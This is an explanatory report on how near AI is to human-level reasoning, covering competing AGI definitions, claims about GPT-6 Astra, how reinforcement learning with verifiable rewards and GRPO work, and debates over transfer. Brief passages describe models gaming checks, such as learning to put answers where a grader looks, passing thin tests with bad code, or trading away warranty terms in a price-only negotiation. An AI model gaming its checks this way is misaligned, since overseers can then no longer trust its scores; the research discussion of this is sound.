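# How close AI is to human-level reasoning in every domain, and which obstacles to artificial general intelligence are claimed

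## What do people mean when they say AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual abilities. Most of the field would accept that definition, but it doesn't specify which people, which abilities, or how to measure them. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase in a 1997 conference paper that was soon forgotten. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s. He and the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a name that would distinguish their goal from the programs of the day, each of which could do only the one task it had learned. Legg put the phrase on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, and OpenAI made AGI its mission five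 years later.

In September 2026 two executives said, more or less, that AGI existed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called the definition "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

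Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang may still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to ask what he meant. In March he had also declared AGI achieved on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post didn't mention that test, and Huang offered no other.

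A few days later, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also compared Astra's results with tests proposed over the decades, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, and noted that the field has no generally accepted test. The Next Web's account differs slightly, crediting Brockman with OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase is still vague. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools and memory.

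The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester quoted the reply in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he conceded that it was "sort of" here.

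### The systems in question

A language model is a very large neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Its developer builds it by pretraining, which means running the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, wherever its predictions are wrong. Predicting text well requires grammar, many facts and some grasp of how one thing follows from another, so the network learns these too. The weights normally stay fixed after training ends.

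A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024. An agent is a model that works towards a goal through many actions, often with tools. It might open a file, run a program, check the result and decide what to try next. A harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another.

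Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A high score is good evidence of a model's ability on those tasks, but most arguments over AGI are about whether it is evidence of anything else. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already raised this issue before Astra. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that people who claim AGI is here confuse benchmark performance, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

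### Competing definitions

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, proposed in 2019 that general intelligence is about learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) restates his definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems that its makers did not prepare it for. Because efficiency is central to this definition, a program that plays chess well after millions of games has shown less intelligence than one that plays an unfamiliar game passably after ten minutes. For the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, AGI would acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The main appeal of this standard is that a developer cannot meet it by loading a model with knowledge, but it is difficult to test a system on "any skill". Walsh complains that the current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, covers fluid intelligence and adaptive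 efficiency and leaves out most of the rest.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and some thirty others took a different route in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. Their yardstick, as Kahn reports, is an adult with a good education: an AGI has to be at least as versatile a thinker, and at least as proficient. To say what that covers, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' best-tested map of human abilities. It yields ten abilities:

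- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of ten abilities counts for a tenth of an overall AGI score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scores are now dated, but the unevenness of GPT-5's results is still informative. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from experience after training, and averaged about 63% on the other nine abilities.

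*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a follow-up that shares an author with the paper, estimates how hard the remaining gaps would be to close. It sorts the advances needed into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a paradigm shift on the scale of pretraining. Khoja and Hiscott put nearly everything in the smallest class. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%, and they saw no reason for the improvement to stop. They were just as confident about intuitive physics, with less evidence, although the best models did barely better than chance on a test of it. Only continual learning seemed to them to need a breakthrough, and Khoja gave a 50% chance that some public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

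They also concluded that perception was probably what held models back on reasoning. Models did far better on visual puzzles when the picture was described in words instead of shown, and enlarging a puzzle, which a person would scarcely notice, made them do worse. This is decent evidence about puzzles. But the reasoning they discuss consists of logic problems, olympiad questions and pattern tests, all of which have known answers. Psychologists can use such tests on people because people who do well on them tend to do well at other kinds of thinking too, but we can't assume the same of language models.

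Google DeepMind has offered two schemes. Its *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. In March 2026 Legg and colleagues added a "cognitive taxonomy" of ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. In the proposed test, as Kahn describes it, an AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education do the same tasks, and the AI must match the median person on all ten faculties. That median person is more ordinary than the one Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, but the rule for combining scores is stricter. An average lets great strength in mathematics offset some weakness elsewhere, whereas under DeepMind's rule a model that beats nearly everyone at nine faculties but falls below the median at the tenth is not AGI.

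Legg gave an informal definition to *The Atlantic*'s Nick Thompson in 2025, saying that an AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He called this "the natural minimum bar" and now speaks of "minimal AGI". The word "minimal" distinguishes his claim from claims about machines that outdo experts or humanity as a whole, though "typically" is nearly as vague as "general".

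Other definitions are economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that this measure undervalues care and ethical judgement. The charter still refers to what a system does, whereas OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition has little to do with intelligence, since a mediocre model with a captive market could meet it and an excellent model could fail to because its maker gave it away.

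The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia suggests looking for signs of AGI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise growth by several percentage points, real rates should rise by roughly as many. Astra's release hardly moved them. Real rates reflect what investors expect, but investors can be slow to react, and an economy can take time to use a tool that works.

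### Generality and level of skill

Distinguishing breadth from skill resolves much of the disagreement. A pocket calculator has superhuman skill at a narrow task, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt anything a user could put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI came with language. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued this in a 2023 essay, pointing out that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text differs from other narrow tasks, such as playing chess, because doing it well takes wide knowledge of the world. On this view, there is no limit to what one can ask of a model that has mastered language.

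One objection is that language is a separate faculty in people, since patients who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but replies that language models have no such clean division between talking and reasoning. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness raises an objection closer to Chollet's, that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. It would read less than a person and learn more from it. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it does what he could do himself, but faster and without a creative spark.

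Agüera y Arcas seems right about generality in his sense, and it is a real achievement that sceptics tend to overlook, but it is a low bar. Being able to attempt a legal brief is very different from being able to write one that a court should accept, and people who say that AGI is near rarely mean that AI can merely attempt such tasks.

### A bet on ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to make the question testable with a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms and lists ten tasks, none of which involve robotics. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had arrived. A panel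 of judges decides the outcome. The bet rules out using ten separate purpose-built systems but allows modest tailoring, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

They describe four of the tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, including when to laugh; reading a new novel with the same understanding; writing short biographies without making anything up; and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two call for experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layman's specification. The last four, which "push to the limits of the most proficient humans", are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

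A reader commented under the original post that the books, screenplays and discoveries require much more than AGI, and Forrester made a similar complaint in September 2026. An AI that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would complete six tasks and still lose, because winning takes eight, including at least two from the top group. Roytburg also misdescribes the standard by giving an Oscar-calibre screenplay as an example of what a well-educated adult can write, when most could not write one. But the bettors said only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that seven would show its absence.

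When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Readers reposted his note in gleem's Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges have until the end of 2027 and beyond to rule. The proof-checking task looks the most achievable. OpenAI has proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model produced the proposed proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. The bet requires the same kind of work, but on twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, with success on all twenty.

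### One model under three definitions

Take Astra, then, and ask whether it is AGI.

By Agüera y Arcas's standard, the system in OpenAI's demonstration is plainly AGI. It formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court, and nobody had to build a separate system for each task. But GPT-4 and its clumsier predecessors also met this standard, so by that standard AGI arrived before September 2026.

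By Chollet's standard, the answer is closer to "perhaps". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of unfamiliar game-like worlds that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The paper also reports that on 96% of levels Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. This is very strong evidence that Astra learns efficiently in such worlds. However, Chollet's definition covers any skill, and the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

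The ten-ability profile gives a third answer, which depends on memory. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model that scores zero for long-term memory storage cannot get past 90%, however good it is at everything else, so it misses the 95% line in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast. Brockman told Stratechery that models have gone "unreasonably far" just by writing notes to themselves in a scratchpad, and he regards whether memories end up in the model's weights as a detail. But Khoja and Hiscott call it a "contortion" when a model uses its working memory to imitate a lasting one, and they expect a real solution to look more like durable changes to the weights. If Astra remembers by taking notes, it fails to qualify as AGI on their scoring but might well qualify on Brockman's, even if both sides agree on every fact about the model.

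None of these verdicts depends on how well Astra would reason about a disputed contract, the causes of a war or whether a company should enter a new market. Yet much of what people want to know when they ask whether AGI is near is whether AI is close to human-level reasoning in every subject. That question is narrower and easier to answer, so this report discusses eyesight, profits and the right use of the word "AGI" only where they bear on it. Human level here has to mean the level of someone competent in the subject, since the median adult knows little about, for example, contract law. Marcus first guessed that Astra would do best in "verifiable domains", where a machine can check the answer, and would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

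## How are reasoning models trained, and why do mathematics and code gain most?

Marcus had good reason to single out verifiable domains. Pretraining text includes many worked solutions, but pretraining doesn't reward a language model for being right. Developers add that reward in a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to the scores. For chatbots, the scores usually came from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. The Allen Institute for AI replaced that network with a program that checks the answer, and in *Tulu 3* (2024) it named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

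The best-known example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The model tried mathematics and coding problems and received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek credits this trial and error with strategies nobody had prescribed, such as checking its own work. An early version, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark. Some human-supervised training added less than two points, bringing the finished R1 to 79.8%. Nature Asia reports both figures and says R1 had not yet improved much at software engineering.

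### One round of training

RLVR repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a problem from the training set.
2. Have the model write several attempts, each with its own chain of working. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Run the verifier, which marks each attempt 1 or 0.
4. Adjust the weights so that the accepted attempts become more probable and the rejected ones less so.
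5. Go back to the first step with the adjusted model.

Nobody shows the model a correct solution at any point. In symbols, training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a problem, y is the model π's attempt at it, and v(x, y) is the verifier's mark. E means the average over problems and attempts, so the first term is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. π₀ is a copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty helps preserve the model's other abilities during training, though several later recipes leave it out.

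The formula has no term for the quality of the working, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning earns the same score of 1 as a sound derivation.

### A worked example

The objective doesn't settle how strongly each attempt should push the weights. An older algorithm trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well the model would do, and then compared each result with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the weight

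Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive weights and the six negative ones add up to zero, so the update shifts probability from the failures to the successes. Other results give other weights:

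| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A lone success or failure among the attempts counts heavily. Because eight attempts are a small sample, GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a version of this limit for whole answers, in which attempt i contributes the smaller of ρᵢAᵢ and clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ. The ratio ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and "clip" keeps that ratio within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2, raising a correct attempt's probability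 by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective.

GRPO gives the same weight to every word of an attempt. If a successful attempt includes a wrong turn, training reinforces the wrong turn too, and only many other attempts can correct this. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step, but this requires a model that can judge steps. The simpler version, with 64 attempts per question and a reward model still doing the scoring, raised a small model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a benchmark of competition mathematics.

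### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

Problems in the top and bottom rows of the table have no effect on the model. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a dead zone, because the model learns nothing from the problems that would extend its abilities furthest. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in ten thousand, it will fail all eight more than 99.9% of the time.

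A good verifier is not enough on its own, as an experiment with Q, a programming language used by financial firms, shows. Tests can check a Q program as easily as any other, but public examples of Q are scarce and its syntax is strange. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) started with a model that solved none of their Q problems. Ordinary GRPO got it to write valid Q 89% of the time, up from 3%, but it solved only 5.0% of the problems. In a second run with the same verifier, they added two solved examples to the prompt for half of the training problems and gradually reduced that share to zero. The resulting model solved 26.3% of the problems when tested without examples.

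Mathematics and mainstream code also have an advantage in pretraining. The internet contains a lot of both, so a pretrained model can already solve a fair number of problems, and RLVR has correct solutions to reinforce.

### Thinking for longer when answering

A reasoning model can also do better after training by using more computation on a question. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so a longer chain of working gives it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. RLVR makes the extra length useful, since a model that can't spot its own mistakes gains little from writing more. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that reasoning models seem to have learned from mathematics and code to back out of errors and to break a problem into parts.

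Another option is to make many attempts and submit the best. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on an early ARC-AGI benchmark by making 1,024 attempts at each problem and choosing among them by a method that OpenAI didn't disclose. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, but a person or program still has to identify it. A proof checker can do so in moments, whereas a client with 64 drafts of a legal opinion would have to read through them.

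Thinking longer about a problem does not change a model's weights, so an hour of work on one problem does not help the model with the next unless it has kept notes. A training update, by contrast, affects every later answer. Developers use both longer thinking and training, and each makes the other more valuable.

### What makes a check useful for training

Toner argues that mathematics and code dominate this kind of training mainly because programs can grade them at scale. If people do the grading, the developer's budget limits how many attempts the model gets, and fewer people can grade harder tasks. In a small experiment reported in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each and about twenty passes through the set. An expert who spent five minutes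 grading each of the roughly 1.2 million attempts would need 100,000 hours.

Toner points out that not every question with a definite answer suits RLVR. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A program can immediately check whether a poem meets a list of formal constraints, even though many different poems could meet them. A useful check must require few resources, be exact and hard to fool, and be available in the millions. Tasks differ a great deal on these counts.

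| Task | Cheap | Exact | Hard to fool | Available in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, usually seconds of computing | Yes, for the statement as written | Yes, unless the statement itself is wrong | Yes |
| Program with tests | Yes, for short programs | Only as far as the tests go | Fairly, since bad code can pass thin tests | Yes |
| Laboratory result | No, it takes days and materials | Fairly, allowing for noise | Fairly, if others repeat it | Rarely |
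| Contract negotiation | No, the results can take years | No, luck and the other side matter | No, a low price can hide bad terms | No |
| Historical interpretation | No, it takes an expert's time | No, good historians disagree | No, fluent prose can hide weak evidence | No |

Models do so well at proofs because a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. Most RLVR in mathematics uses a cruder program that compares the final answer with a key. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the rule about where in the response the answer had to appear, scores rose even for the model that had not been trained with RLVR. So in a short training run, a model partly learns to put its answer where the program checks for it.

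Laboratory results are hard to use as a training signal mostly because experiments are slow and expensive, so faster experiments or good simulations would help. Contracts and history are harder. A developer could simulate a negotiation and reward the lowest price, but training would then favour a model that gives up the warranty to get it. A program can usefully check that a historian's quotations are genuine, but it can't grade how much weight the historian gives them. Developers do have substitutes for a verifier in such subjects, chiefly reward models and rubrics, but all of them are somewhat less exact.

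### New ability or more dependable ability?

Researchers agree that RLVR raises scores but dispute whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on those it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether RLVR expands the set of problems a model can solve. It used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows roughly what the model can solve given many attempts.

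For example, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before RLVR, then solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 would rise from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 would fall from over 99% to 50%. The original model would nearly always solve both problems at least once within 256 attempts, while the trained model would solve only the first.

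Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and found this pattern in nearly all their tests. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

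Checking only final answers can't rule out that the original models were guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved in a school-level set. For 24 of 25, the original model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. The results were similar in coding, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is close to impossible. Their evidence that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the originals is weaker. Part of it rests on showing that the original model assigned such reasoning a high probability, which they tested on just two problems.

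Researchers have since mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what they mean. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses should occur on problems the original model rarely solved, because training can lock the model into a common wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one. Such losses would reflect a defect in the training procedure and would be weak evidence about whether the model has learned anything on other problems.

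Chen and colleagues go further and argue that pass@256 is a biased measure. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%, so more training on that problem can't raise the score and may lower it by making the model's attempts less varied. Most RLVR training is on such problems. In their runs, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the training set raised accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

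Then they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on hard benchmarks. The model would have learned nothing from such problems under GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to its group. Their method instead gives each wrong attempt −1, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. This is the best evidence that RLVR can extend a model's range unaided, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 by ten points on a 2025 mathematics competition, but the competition has only thirty questions, so the gain is about three questions.

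Cai and colleagues got larger gains with help from a stronger model. They found problems at the edge of what a model could solve, showed it the stronger model's worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test problems the original models had left unsolved, 226 became solvable, but 38 that they had solved no longer were, leaving 350 unsolved. The new methods may well have come from the stronger model, so this doesn't really refute Yue and colleagues, who had already said that distillation works. It does show that a few examples can have a large effect. Plain RLVR's results also varied more here than its average suggests, as it tripled one model's pass@256 on a competition and sharply reduced another's on an easier test.

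Another reply is that more reliable steps add up to new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves the small steps a model can already take until it can complete chains that used to be out of reach. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a ten-step solution about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed about 60% of the time, and the ratio between the two success rates grows as chains get longer.

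Experiments on combining skills support this up to a point. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles and puzzles whose solutions had a structure absent from training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked problems, where the answer to the first feeds into the second, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and they scored near zero when it required an unfamiliar strategy. The form of the practice is the most likely explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that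 training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combination.

In these experiments, RLVR has not clearly led models to invent new methods. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this directly in *Select and Improve*, using an artificial arithmetic that a small model couldn't have met in pretraining. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations and others for the unknown starting number. They taught one model to reason forwards, one backwards, and one to do either at random, then trained all three with RLVR on longer problems. The first two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither came up with the method it hadn't been taught. The third reached at least 95% because it learned which method suited which problem.

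So RLVR selects, refines and combines what a model can already do, at least in the models that academics can afford to train, which here range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Leading companies use far more computing and publish little about how they use it, so the same limits may not hold for the models that proved open conjectures in 2026. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as having an ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in ten thousand attempts to one in two, Yue and colleagues would say that the model had the ability all along, while anyone who needed the solution would say that it gained the ability through training.

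### Making checkable problems in bulk

Human-written mathematics and coding problems are finite, so researchers have begun to generate practice problems automatically. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write families of puzzles as computer code. Each family, or environment, contains a generator that produces new problems at a chosen difficulty and a verifier that checks the answers. In one environment, the generator fills a grid with random numbers and asks for the route from the top left corner to the bottom right with the smallest total, moving only right or down. A model that has to reason through the grid in words can easily make a mistake. The verifier computes the smallest total exactly and compares the model's answer with it, and it can do this for millions of grids.

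The researchers began with about 100 keywords and asked for eight environments for each. They then used a language model to check the results for faulty code, vague questions and loopholes, and removed environments that didn't get harder when they were meant to. That left 418 environments and 16,000 training problems. After RLVR on these, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and commonsense tasks, and from 11.2% to 14.3% on a harder successor. Its score on school mathematics also rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, although none of the environments was built from mathematics problems. Spreading the same number of problems over more environments helped, which suggests that variety matters as well as volume.

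The BIG-Bench Hard result is weaker evidence because He and colleagues drew many of their keywords from that benchmark's own tasks. The keywords are only a word or two long and could hardly leak answers, but they do steer the training towards the kinds of task the benchmark tests. The mathematics result is more convincing in this respect.

Methods like this go beyond competition problems and code to cover logic, scheduling, searching and spatial puzzles. The same approach could extend to office tasks with a definite end state, such as a calendar that has to contain the right meeting. Toner guessed in 2025 that developers would find automatic checks for some further subjects, but only for a small proportion of what people want AI to do. ReSyn fits that guess, since He and colleagues first removed topics that didn't suit rule-based checks. A pipeline of this sort can generate any number of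 puzzles about assigning staff to projects, but nobody has yet shown how it could write a function that checks whether the company should have taken on those projects.

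## Why do some argue that reasoning in other subjects needs an undiscovered method?

In 2025 Toner reduced the issue to two questions: where else, beyond mathematics and code, a program can grade answers to hard problems, and how much training on those subjects improves a model at everything else. She thought rapid progress required either that programs could grade many more subjects, so developers could train on them directly, or that skills transferred well enough to make this unnecessary. She noticed that machine-learning researchers were often optimistic about these questions, while less technical people were more doubtful, partly because they hadn't seen the evidence. But some very technical people also expect few new gradable subjects and little transfer, and they conclude that an essential method is missing.

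### The argument in four premises

No single author sets out the whole argument, but the usual version comes to this:

1. Recent gains in reasoning come mainly from training on checkable tasks.
2. Most questions outside mathematics, code and parts of science have no cheap check.
3. Gains on checkable tasks transfer too little, meaning that they do too little for a model's work on other tasks.
4. Substitute scores, such as another model's opinion of an essay, fail when a developer trains hard against them. The score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

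Therefore general reasoning needs a method that nobody has found.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because developers could also pay experts to write worked examples in each subject. Toner's best guess was that training on checkable tasks would make models learn so quickly that a few hundred or a few thousand such examples would be enough for excellent work in many other subjects. She was unsure how broadly one set of examples would generalise. Developers would need no new method if a single set could teach a model to be a personal assistant, but if booking flights and scheduling meetings each needed their own set, developers would never finish, and the sceptics would be right in practice. So the argument also has to assume that hand-made examples generalise narrowly.

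### No transfer, too little transfer, or impossible in principle

The strongest version of the third premise is that nothing carries over from mathematics to other subjects. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, raised this possibility after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026. He wrote that the new model might be a real step towards AGI, or it might be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He didn't choose between the two, because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, failure rate or training data.

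The forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* is less cautious. It lists six problems (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability) and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. A reader objected that OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, which require spotting a pattern from a few examples. Although o3 chose each answer from many attempts, the reader doubted that GPT-3 could have done as well with a trillion attempts. The essay's author replied that AI had long had a tiny amount of generalisation and still did. But this reply is about the amount of generalisation, whereas the essay had denied any progress at all. Zero transfer is also hard to reconcile with the ReSyn experiment, in which practice on puzzles improved a small model's school mathematics.

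The claim that transfer exists but is too small is much harder to dismiss. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning on language models would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis thought having AI grade AI might help, but only by a fixed amount. The post pictures a model's competence as separate points, each a problem whose solution was in the training data, with a small area around it. A model can therefore do one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. Several readers gave the post's overall picture a 60–80% chance of being right. Another agreed with nearly all of the criticism but still expected human-level AI fairly soon, from adding memory and self-directed learning to language models, which this reader thought would take a lot of work but no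 breakthrough.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, reached a similar view. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first.

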